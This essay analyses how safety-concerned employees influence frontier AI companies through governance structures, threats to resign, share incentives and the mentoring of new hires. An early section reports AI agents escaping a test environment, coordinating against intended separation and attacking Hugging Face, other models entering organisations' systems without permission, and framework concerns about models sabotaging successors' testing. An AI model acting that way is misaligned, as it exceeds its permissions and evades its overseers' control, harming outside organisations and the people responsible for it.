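# How safety-concerned employees can influence frontier AI companies from within

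## How decisions are made at a frontier AI company, and how staff can affect them

A frontier AI company, or frontier lab, trains some of the world's most capable AI models. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some employees of these companies think that advanced AI could cause severe harm, and they try to get their employers to reduce that risk. They may hold any job, from recruiter to chip engineer to safety researcher. They argue with managers, write letters with colleagues, turn down certain projects or threaten to resign. How much they can achieve depends on who makes their company's decisions and how.

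### What the companies do, and what worries their staff

A model is first pretrained, which means it learns from a vast body of text and other data on tens of thousands of specialised chips. The company then trains it further to shape its behaviour, tests it, sells access to it and uses it internally. This is expensive. Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, while its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A company with commitments this large has to keep selling better models, and anyone who proposes slowing down has to take that into account.

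Safety concerns run from misuse by people to loss of control over the systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the company's safety framework, its published policy on the tests and safeguards a model needs. It covers models that could help someone with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could replace the rare specialists a team would otherwise need to design new weapons of these kinds. It also covers models with enough access inside an AI company to sabotage the training or testing of their successors, and models that could automate AI research.

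Loss of control has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reviewed the published details. It reported that roughly 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) found a way to communicate although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems without permission.

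### Who holds which decision

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds and sells OpenAI's models. The business is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this arrangement in 2025, they obtained a stricter rule for safety and security matters, on which the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a release.

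The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up others. *Not For Private Gain* counts this in OpenAI's favour but doubts that the committee can do its job, because its members serve part-time and there is no public evidence that anyone works for them full-time. The foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Part-time members know mostly what employees tell them, so staff can affect a release through what they report, even without a formal say over it.

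At Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining board seats. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive; it can only choose and remove directors, who could (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). The four trustees in office in October 2026 were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety.

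Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, also provides for a class of stock that goes only to employees other than the founders. The stock pays nothing but carries a vote on "certain limited matters". According to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, founders in a dispute with the trust would need their employees' support, which gives employees a narrow but real power.

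Google DeepMind is a unit of Google and answers to Google's management and to the board of the parent company, Alphabet. It has no trust or foundation above it. It adopted its own safety framework in 2024, after Anthropic had published the first such policy.

Investors have less voting power than you would expect from the size of their investments. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic stock at its offer price, but the special class of stock that the company issues to such partners normally carries no vote. Investors can still attach conditions to their money. According to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, SoftBank made part of its $40 billion investment in OpenAI in April 2025 depend on a restructuring like the one that followed.

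So much for who sits where. The decisions themselves differ a good deal in how much formal oversight they get.

Release decisions get the most oversight. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group below the board committee judges whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the safety framework, and the company publishes regular Risk Reports on its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the board and the trust need to approve a Risk Report only when the company justifies going ahead partly by how little risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

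The decision whether to train a model at all rests much more with executives. Anthropic used to say that it would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful rivals. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks, as HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported, and moved dozens of employees from model development to security and monitoring. OpenAI also paused some training of its model Astra in the summer, when the model neared the highest danger level for hacking in OpenAI's own framework. It resumed its largest run on August 28.

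Executives also decide how much computing power and how many staff safety work gets. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals. It had not, so a safety team there has no promised minimum to cite when another team wants the same chips.

Senior leaders also make the decisions about lobbying. In the autumn of 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. It would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts how Amodei personally answered the criticism at length, listing sacrifices the company had made for safety.

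Research decisions are different because many are too small and too technical for any board. On June 27, 2026, more than three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, staff responding to odd agent activity traced it to a test then under way and advised that stopping the test "was not required". These employees effectively made the decision themselves, rather than trying to influence it from below. It is not public whether the board's committee knew of the earlier failures.

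### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard account of how staff can respond to decisions they don't make themselves comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, association or state gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaining, arguing or organising, which he called voice. An engineer who writes a memo against a release is using voice, while one who resigns, whether quietly or with a public statement, has chosen exit.

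Managers have more reason to listen to an employee's concerns when that employee could leave and the company would feel the loss. AI researchers are scarce and rival companies want to hire them, so their threat to leave is serious.

But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about a decline are often the first to leave, and they would have objected the most had they stayed. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers most likely to protest switched to lorries, and the state covered the railway's losses, so neither complaints nor lost revenue put pressure on management to improve. Similarly, if an AI company's worried researchers can all find work at a more careful rival within a month, the company could be left with plenty of applicants to replace them but nobody inside who would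 object.

Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. It gives them time to try voice first, and it makes any threat to leave more forceful. Voice therefore works best when exit is possible but isn't the obvious first choice.

Hirschman added a complication that fits AI closely. Someone who stops buying a bad car is done with it. Someone who leaves an organisation that produces a public harm goes on living with the harm. A researcher who resigns over the risk of catastrophe escapes responsibility for the work but none of the danger, and may have given up the best position from which to reduce it. (Whether that is a good enough reason to stay is another matter, and people who share the same fears disagree about it bitterly.)

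### What counts as influence

Staff influence a decision when the company decides differently from how it would have decided had they not acted. The comparison is with a course of events that nobody can observe. In terms of probability, the influence of a staff action on a decision is

P(decision, given that staff act) − P(decision, given that they do not).

If a petition raises the chance that a company will delay a model from 70% to 80%, it has added ten percentage points, even if the signers see the delay as their victory.

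Suppose forty engineers at an AI company ask management to delay a release by a month for more testing. Two weeks later, management announces a one-month delay and thanks them for speaking up. But the data centre that was to run the model had fallen behind schedule, so the launch would have slipped by a month anyway. The engineers had no influence on the date, though they may have influenced how the extra month was used. If management would otherwise have spent it polishing the product, but spent it on testing because of the engineers' request, then the request led to the extra testing.

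In real cases, it is often hard to tell whether staff influenced a decision. Amodei described the delay of Anthropic's next model as precautionary and said that no incident or specific concern had prompted it. That account is equally consistent with months of pressure from worried staff and with none. People at a company have reasons to overstate or understate staff influence. A chief executive may want to look responsive to employees or to look in charge, and employees like to think that their letter mattered.

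A record of visible protests can also understate employees' influence. When executives drop a plan because they expect a revolt, there is no petition, resignation or announcement to count. This kind of influence may be larger than the influence of visible protests.

Good evidence that a protest changed a decision therefore has to cover the decision as well as the protest, since timing alone shows little. Sworn testimony such as Kolter's is unusually good because it connects a particular body's request to a particular delay. Internal documents from before and after a protest would also help, as would a comparison with a rival that faced the same commercial situation but no protest.

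### Bahat's case for the power of staff

In January 2025 the venture capitalist Roy Bahat argued in Brookings' *Researchers United?* that outsiders who care about AI's effects pay too much attention to chief executives and too little to the people who build the models, whom he calls society's first and last line of defence. His main reason is that few people can do this work, and a lab that loses them may not survive. He adds that employees hear more criticism than their leaders do, have less pride at stake in changing their minds, and can act faster than a legislature.

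Bahat mostly recommends ordinary ways for employees to speak up. They can press for particular tests, hold leaders to their promises, and resist hiring only "true believers". Those who already care about the risks can share their beliefs with new hires, who he thinks are often more enamoured of their employer and more hesitant to raise critical questions. Employees can also work with people at other companies on approaches that a whole industry might adopt. He would also like formal structures, such as an employee-elected board member or a works council (a body of staff representatives that advises management in some countries).

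Bahat acknowledges that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that the leaders control the budgets. He adds that some people have resigned after finding they could not change their company's direction, and that others took their places, "often with similar ideas". But if the replacements think alike and the company carries on, losing a few researchers hurts it less than his argument from scarcity requires.

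The essay is a commentary by an interested party and contains no measurements. Bahat discloses that he had been investing in AI for more than a decade. An investor has an obvious reason to like a remedy that comes from inside the companies and that, Bahat suggests, need not slow them down. He also praises employees who leave to found competitors, the sort of company venture capitalists fund. These interests don't make him wrong. He showed drafts to people at several of the labs, who confirmed the main argument, though some readers disagreed with parts of it. He also reports that executives privately agree about how powerful their staff are, but readers can't check this.

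One of his premises has since become weaker. Bahat thought that employees have less incentive than their leaders to maximise the value of company stock at all costs. When Anthropic went public 22 months later, employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, and most existing shareholders had to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. For those months at least, many of the employees Bahat wants to speak up have a lot of money that depends on the share price.

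## Why companies depend on their researchers, and how much power that gives staff

Bahat argues that staff have leverage, meaning power over a company's decision that comes from being able to harm the company. Employees can do that harm by leaving or by refusing work. This leverage helps with safety only if few people can push the most capable models further, a company that loses some of them needs a long time to replace them, their absence does it serious harm, and enough of them care about safety to make a threat and mean it.

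### How well the argument holds up

In his Brookings essay, Bahat cites an AI technologist's estimate that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He wrote that the number had grown by early 2025, but that standout researchers still received $5 million or more a year. The pay is better evidence than the estimate that companies depend on these researchers, since companies rarely pay that much for people they could easily replace.

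The companies were still competing for the same people in 2026. In July, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded, and within days there were reports that she was rejoining OpenAI.

These moves are good evidence that researchers are scarce, but they do little to show that replacing one is slow. Bahat reasons that a doctorate takes years to earn. That limits supply across the industry, but a company with enough money can hire a trained researcher from a rival within weeks. It may not keep that person, though. Meta spent heavily on recruits for its superintelligence group, and several soon left.

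Departures harm companies beyond the cost of hiring replacements. Axios describes interrupted projects, unsettled colleagues and companies that repeatedly pay to recruit from the same small group. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that Anthropic told investors it might fail to retain key staff. But its prospectus has 93 pages of risks, and most companies would list this one.

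The weakest part of the argument is the link to safety, because the employees a company most fears losing may not be those most worried about safety. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness and Superalignment teams, which both worked on the risks of advanced AI. Rosie Campbell, a member of the AGI Readiness team, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that members could look for other jobs in the company but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, according to Piedmont Exedra. She left the company. When a company dissolves a team, it has presumably decided that it can manage without some of the team's members.

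Public figures on the size of safety teams are scarce, so computing power is a rough substitute. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic gave safety work about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Safety research may need fewer chips per person than training does, so safety's share of staff could be higher. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* noted that Anthropic told investors it has to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety, without giving a figure for safety. High pay for scarce researchers is a sign of their leverage, but it also uses money that could go to safety or computing power.

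Concern about safety extends well beyond the safety teams. The Next Web reported that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed a letter warning that AI development could outpace people's ability to control it. OpenAI and Anthropic eventually supported the letter, so signing it took less courage than defying an employer would have.

Safety staff can also gain leverage from colleagues who are harder to replace. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that AI companies are afraid their staff will conclude that they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. The Next Web argues that once every lab can offer millions, pay no longer sets one apart, but its mission might. Alignment researchers' moves are consistent with these arguments. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) describes Anthropic as continuing to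 draw them away from OpenAI. If researchers who build the models also choose employers on these grounds, a safety team's public complaint could hurt a company far more than losing the team would.

### A worked example

Suppose that thirty researchers ask their company to delay a model for further testing, and say they will resign if it refuses. (The numbers are invented.) Replacing each of them would cost $15 million in recruitment, higher pay and lost work, or $450 million for all thirty. The delay would cost $300 million. For simplicity, assume that all thirty stay if the company grants the delay, and that either all of them leave or none do if it refuses.

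Let p be the chance, in management's eyes, that they would all leave after a refusal. Refusing then costs the company p × $450 million on average, while conceding costs $300 million for certain. The company gains by conceding only if

p × 450 > 300, which means p > 2/3.

If management puts the chance at 60%, it expects refusal to cost $270 million, so it refuses. At 75%, the expected cost rises to about $338 million, so it concedes. The researchers could also ask for a shorter delay. If that cost the company $150 million, it would do better to grant the delay whenever the chance was above one third.

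Employees earn their shares over several years and normally forfeit any that are unvested when they leave. If each researcher had $4 million of unvested shares, resigning would cost the group $120 million.

The researchers lose nothing if the threat works. But if management refuses, each of them has to decide whether to give up $4 million even though leaving would no longer win the delay. Some would leave anyway, on principle or because they no longer trusted the company. Others would find reasons to stay, and management can anticipate this. Suppose it lowers its estimate of the chance that they carry out the threat from 75% to 50%. The expected cost of refusing falls to $225 million, and the company now refuses, although the model is no safer and the researchers are no easier to replace.

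Unvested shares can also raise the threshold. If the forfeited shares go back to the company, and the $15 million doesn't already account for that, each departure costs a net $11 million. Losing all thirty would then cost $330 million, and the threshold for conceding would rise to 300/330, or about 91%.

A rival could cancel much of this effect by offering each researcher $4 million to join, which would make the threat believable again. But a researcher who fears a race between AI companies may not want to help another competitor.

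The example leaves out how the company and other staff might react. The company might refuse a demand it could afford to grant, to avoid encouraging more. The thirty might also persuade fifty more to leave, which would make the $450 million figure far too low. The researchers also have to trust each other, since the first to resign may find that nobody follows. To address this problem, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge that would bind signers only once enough others had signed.

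### OpenAI in November 2023

The clearest case of staff leverage at a frontier company concerned who would lead it, not whether to delay a model. On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four directors approved the decision, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. Sutskever had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026). Another of the four, Helen Toner, later testified that there was no single cause. The directors were worried about Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight.

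OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day, and so did several senior researchers. A third director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. The directors were reluctant to say why they had acted. Mira Murati, their interim chief executive, and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, then announced a new research group for Altman and Brockman to run.

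On Monday, employees circulated a letter threatening to join that group unless the directors resigned and the two men came back. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed early in the day, CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* reported. By the evening, 747 of 770 had signed (97%), according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was among them, and he testified in 2026 that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. The signers alleged that the board had said the company's destruction would be consistent with OpenAI's mission, a remark that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) also reported.

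The board resisted at first. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had approved his dismissal left the board, as Courthouse News later reported.

The staff clearly had leverage. Management in the worked example had to weigh losing thirty people, while OpenAI's directors had to weigh losing nearly everyone to an employer apparently ready to take them. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the letter wasn't the only reason he came back. But the investors couldn't vote out the nonprofit's directors, whereas the employees could resign and leave those directors with almost nothing to govern.

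It is less clear whether they would have left. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, which drew on interviews by Business Insider, quotes a former employee who called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Wccftech, citing the same interviews, reported that Microsoft's promise to match pay was only verbal and that some employees felt pressure to sign. Anyone who didn't sign also risked standing out if Altman returned. These accounts are few and anonymous, but they suggest that the 97% figure overstates how many employees were ready to leave. The threat could still work, because the board only had to find the risk of losing them too great.

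Money partly explains why so many signed. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged that the deal was almost certain to fail without Altman. The lead buyer, Thrive Capital, was proceeding on the assumption that he would return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. In the worked example, shares make researchers less willing to leave. At OpenAI, they gave employees a reason to threaten to leave, because accepting the board's decision also put their money at risk. Employees would normally have a financial reason not to support a demand to delay a profitable model, so the success of the 2023 letter is weak evidence that a safety demand would attract anything like 97% of staff.

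The episode also shows that staff can use their leverage against people trying to restrain a company. The directors whom the signers helped to remove had been trying to hold the chief executive to account, and Campbell testified that she worried about the new directors' lack of comparable safety experience. Many signers may nonetheless have believed that the board was wrecking an organisation whose mission they shared.

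*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that if a company paused its most advanced work, the researchers who build its models might revolt as OpenAI's staff did, or leave for a rival that hadn't paused. These researchers tend to have high status and long-standing connections, so they could bring colleagues with them. A company that expects this has a strong reason never to pause.

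The post recommends giving such staff early warning, other projects or paid leave. A commenter adds that companies should pay them mostly in money that keeps its value if the work stops, rather than in a share of future profits. Anthropic did much as the post suggests when it gave developers other work during its November 2026 delay, though a year-long pause would test their patience much more.

### Shares and visas

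Anthropic's stock market listing that month greatly increased how much money its employees had at stake. Someone who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have about $66 million once it had all vested, according to a New York Times analysis that Weinberg cites in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* cites an estimate that about 5,100 of the company's 5,300 employees held stock worth more than $1 million, and about 600 held more than $100 million. It also quotes Andrew Benson, who told CNN that very few employees had left and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving.

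But valuable stock doesn't necessarily keep employees from leaving, because they generally keep whatever has vested after they resign. The limits on early sales don't change that, since they cover former employees as well as current ones, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Someone with $10 million in vested stock and little left to vest can afford to quit, whereas a recent hire with nearly everything unvested has much more to lose. The listing probably made it easier for many early employees to leave and harder for later ones.

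Both groups still have an interest in the share price. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most have to schedule their sales well in advance. Because these employees can't trade on what they have just heard, executives can share sensitive information with them more freely, which may help staff who want to speak up.

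Even employees who plan to give their money away have a reason to want the share price to rise. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that employees who joined before May 17, 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and that the company adds three shares for each one pledged. A researcher who plans to fund safety work this way may find it harder to judge whether a delay that hurts the stock is worthwhile.

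OpenAI's employees are in a different position. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but Altman signalled that it wouldn't go ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Staff of a private company usually need it to arrange or allow share sales, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, so management keeps some control over when they can sell their stock.

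For some researchers, a visa matters more than stock. Someone in the United States on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled foreign workers, normally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A sought-after researcher can avoid this deadline by arranging a job at a rival before resigning. It is much harder to walk out in protest without another job, or to risk dismissal by speaking out. Visas therefore weaken the threats to quit of people who don't want to work at any frontier company more than those of people who would happily move to a competitor.

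### Growth, and AI that does the research

Companies have also grown quickly. OpenAI had 770 employees at the time of the letter and has about 4,500 now. Anthropic went from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so thirty researchers would have gone from about 3% of its staff to less than 0.6%. These percentages exaggerate the change in their leverage, because a new salesperson can't replace a researcher. But it is harder to organise 5,000 people than 770, and newcomers may have joined for different reasons. A source told Axios that Amodei has privately worried that new recruits are coming for the money and not the mission. In public, he told investors that Anthropic turns down technically talented people who don't fit its culture, Weinberg reported.

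Revenue has grown faster than staff, which makes delay more expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, while its headcount grew a little more than fivefold, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In the worked example, if the delay cost more than $450 million, the company would refuse even if it were certain that all thirty would leave.

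AI could also weaken researchers' leverage by making them cheaper to replace. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't define a "contribution" or give the share of this code that is used without human changes.

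The amount of research AI does is a better guide than the amount of code it writes to whether the company still needs its scientists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, Mint reported. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the measured work ran without people. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, more than five for every employee.

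So far Anthropic has not needed fewer people. In October 2025, when Claude was already writing about 90% of the code, Amodei said the company would need just as many engineers and perhaps more, according to Mint's *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI*. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, later said it had hired a lot more people because Claude made them more productive, according to Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by*. In August 2026 the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

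People still do the steps that limit how fast projects move. The Decoder reported that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review takes up a tenth of a project's time and AI makes everything else instant, the project can go only ten times faster. Losing an engineer who reviews the work of hundreds of AI agents may hurt a company more than losing one who wrote code by hand. Automation could therefore give a few senior people more leverage for a while, even as it reduces everyone else's.

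That would last only until AI could do the reviewing and directing too. In the worked example, if AI cut the cost of replacing each researcher from $15 million to below $10 million, losing all thirty would cost less than the delay, so even a threat by all thirty to leave would not be enough. Axios found that some researchers already see a narrowing window in which their expertise commands a premium, and worry that their bargaining power will shrink as AI takes over more of the work. Anyone who intends to use leverage for safety therefore has a reason to do it soon.

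### Whether a listed company fears departures more

Listing a company on the stock market arguably gives its staff more power, whatever it does to their finances. A company that sells shares has to tell investors what could go wrong, and it can be held liable for misleading them. A researcher who resigns and describes a danger that the company played down could therefore give shareholders grounds to sue, besides embarrassing the company. The State of AI made a version of this argument after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026. It argued that talking openly about danger had helped the company's brand but would now have a downside.

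Anthropic's listing offers little support for this so far. Investors had Coxon's warning and 93 pages of risks to consider, but they still sought several times the number of shares on offer. The company sold the shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first suggested. The price might have been higher without the resignation, but there was no large visible loss. Investors may also react differently to a specific warning than to a general one about AI. If a departing employee showed that a company had concealed a failed safety test, investors would have new information to use in valuing the shares, and regulators would have something to investigate.

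The effect should also be smaller at Google DeepMind and Meta. Google's parent company and Meta have long been publicly traded and make most of their money from advertising, so a researcher's resignation is less likely to trouble their shareholders. Anthropic sells little besides its models, so a loss of confidence in them would affect its share price much more directly.

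## How existing staff shape the views of new hires

Employees will only threaten to leave over safety if they care about it, and at a fast-growing company most employees are new. At least four in five of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined within the previous 21 months. New hires' views on AI risk depend partly on whom the company chooses and partly on socialisation, the process by which newcomers learn what people in an organisation believe, reward and leave unsaid. Safety-concerned staff can affect both, because they interview candidates, give introductory talks, mentor new colleagues and answer their awkward early questions. They have reason to start early, because even fairly new hires can affect which features get priority and how a company tests a model, as Bahat notes in his Brookings essay.

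No one appears to have published a study tracking how people's views on risk change after they join a frontier AI company. The evidence comes from other workplaces, laboratory experiments, and some testimony from people who have left AI companies.

### From hiring to departure

Schneider (1987) argued in *The People Make the Place* that an organisation behaves as it does because of the people in it, and that a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition determines who those people are. People apply to organisations that seem to share their values, the organisations hire the applicants who seem to fit, and employees who fit badly leave. As a result, the staff grow more alike, and Schneider expected such organisations to become ingrown and slow to change.

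If this is right, a concerned employee may do more good by sitting on a hiring panel than by giving lunchtime talks. But the evidence is patchy, and it is weakest for attraction. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA theory*, compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of the companies' employees and senior managers, and with those of people seeking similar work elsewhere. Once he allowed for occupation, applicants' values no longer particularly matched those of the company they had chosen, so they seemed to be choosing a kind of work rather than a company. *Do People Make the Place?* reports an experiment in which each participant was offered jobs at two organisations. Of the needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between those who chose one organisation and those who chose the other.

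Values may influence who applies to an AI company more than who applies to a utility company, because an AI company tells applicants that its product might endanger humanity. Still, a researcher could apply to Anthropic mainly because it has many chips.

Selection and attrition have somewhat better support. Billsberry reviews a study of 12,739 managers at 142 American organisations, which found that each organisation's managers tended towards a distinct personality profile. Another study, of 939 executives in 93 top teams at banks and financial companies, found that executives who differed more from the rest of their team were more likely to leave, although it compared traits such as age and education, not values. A third, of 344 British managers, found no sign of attrition but did find differences between departments of the same organisation, which suggests that each department reproduces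 its own type. If so, an AI company's safety team could keep hiring people worried about safety while the team that trains the models hired few, and company-wide survey results would not show the difference.

Anthropic hires for fit, as Amodei told its investors. "Mission fit" can mean believing that advanced AI could do severe harm, or believing that Anthropic is the right company to build it. Someone who believes only the first will probably be quicker to object when the company changes course. An interviewer who wants colleagues like that needs to ask about the two beliefs separately.

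Once people arrive, the company has to teach them how things work. *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977; final version 1979) describes the choices an organisation makes in doing this, often without noticing. It can train newcomers in a group or one at a time, in a formal course or on the job. It can give them an experienced person to copy or leave them to work out the role for themselves. It can also affirm the identity they bring or try to replace it.

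These choices affect how much people conform. Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, explains the link through anxiety. Newcomers who know exactly what the organisation expects feel little anxiety and conform. Those who are very anxious either conform for safety or rebel. Those who are moderately anxious are secure enough to take risks and unsure enough to think for themselves.

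Epstein tested the theory at a computer firm that had grown by more than 20% a year, interviewing 13 supervisors in its main engineering group. They described a "sink or swim" place where engineers learned about levels and careers "by osmosis". Six of the theory's seven predictions held. The firm consistently chose individualistic, creative people, so its staff ended up rather similar to one another. The study is small and old, and Epstein interviewed the people doing the socialising rather than the new hires. But the firm resembles an AI company much more than a British utility does.

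In *Socialization tactics*, Ashforth and Saks surveyed business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Those who had been through a more structured, collective induction reported more commitment to the organisation and less intention to quit, but also less effort to change how their job was done. So a structured induction course on AI risk might produce loyal employees who know the company's safety framework but rarely question it.

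Mentoring may be a better tool for concerned staff than talks or reading groups. When an organisation trains new hires one at a time, each one's outlook depends heavily on their teacher, and Epstein notes that if the teachers are all alike, the new hires will become alike too. Talks and reading groups mostly attract people who are already interested, but a company may assign a mentor someone who has never thought about loss of control, such as a chip engineer. Concerned employees would therefore probably be most useful as mentors outside the safety team.

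Newcomers also watch what happens to people who ask questions. After OpenAI took on Pentagon contracts, some employees raised concerns about military use. Altman told them that they might think one American strike good and another bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, which drew on a profile in The New Yorker. There is a respectable case that elected governments, and not engineers, should decide on military strikes. A new employee who heard the exchange would nonetheless learn something about which subjects are open for discussion, and might apply the lesson more widely than Altman meant it. (Fear of speaking up has other causes too.)

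Departures change which colleagues new hires can copy. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left OpenAI by that August, after the two heads of its Superalignment team, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman, the chief executive, explained the loss of safety researchers by saying that his "vibes" don't fit much of traditional AI safety. This is close to Schneider's theory that people who don't fit leave. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote on leaving that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". Someone who joined either company after these people left would have had to learn about their concerns second-hand.

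### How growth dilutes concern

Take a company of 1,000 people, of whom 40% are concerned about severe harm from AI. It hires another 1,000, of whom 15% are concerned. (The percentages are invented, since no frontier company publishes figures like these.) If nobody leaves or changes their mind, the concerned share falls to

(400 + 150) / 2,000 = 27.5%.

Nobody has become less worried, and the number of worried employees has grown, but their share of the staff has fallen from two in five to just over one in four.

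Now let the existing staff persuade a fifth of the 850 hires who arrived unconcerned. That adds 170 people:

(400 + 150 + 170) / 2,000 = 36%.

To get the same result through hiring alone, the company would have needed 32% of its recruits to be concerned when they joined, more than double the actual share. Persuasion on this scale doesn't require much from each person, because the 400 concerned employees would need to win over fewer than 200 newcomers between them.

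Keeping the share at 40% would take 250 conversions, or about 29% of the unconcerned hires. That percentage is the same however fast the company grows, but faster growth leaves each concerned employee with more people to persuade. Anthropic grew from 940 people to 5,300 in those 21 months. With the same invented percentages, 376 of the original staff would have been concerned, and they would have needed to persuade 1,090 newcomers, nearly three each, while doing their jobs. Without any persuasion, the share would have fallen to about 19%. Newly concerned hires can help persuade others, but they first need time to settle in and gain some standing, and by then the next group is arriving.

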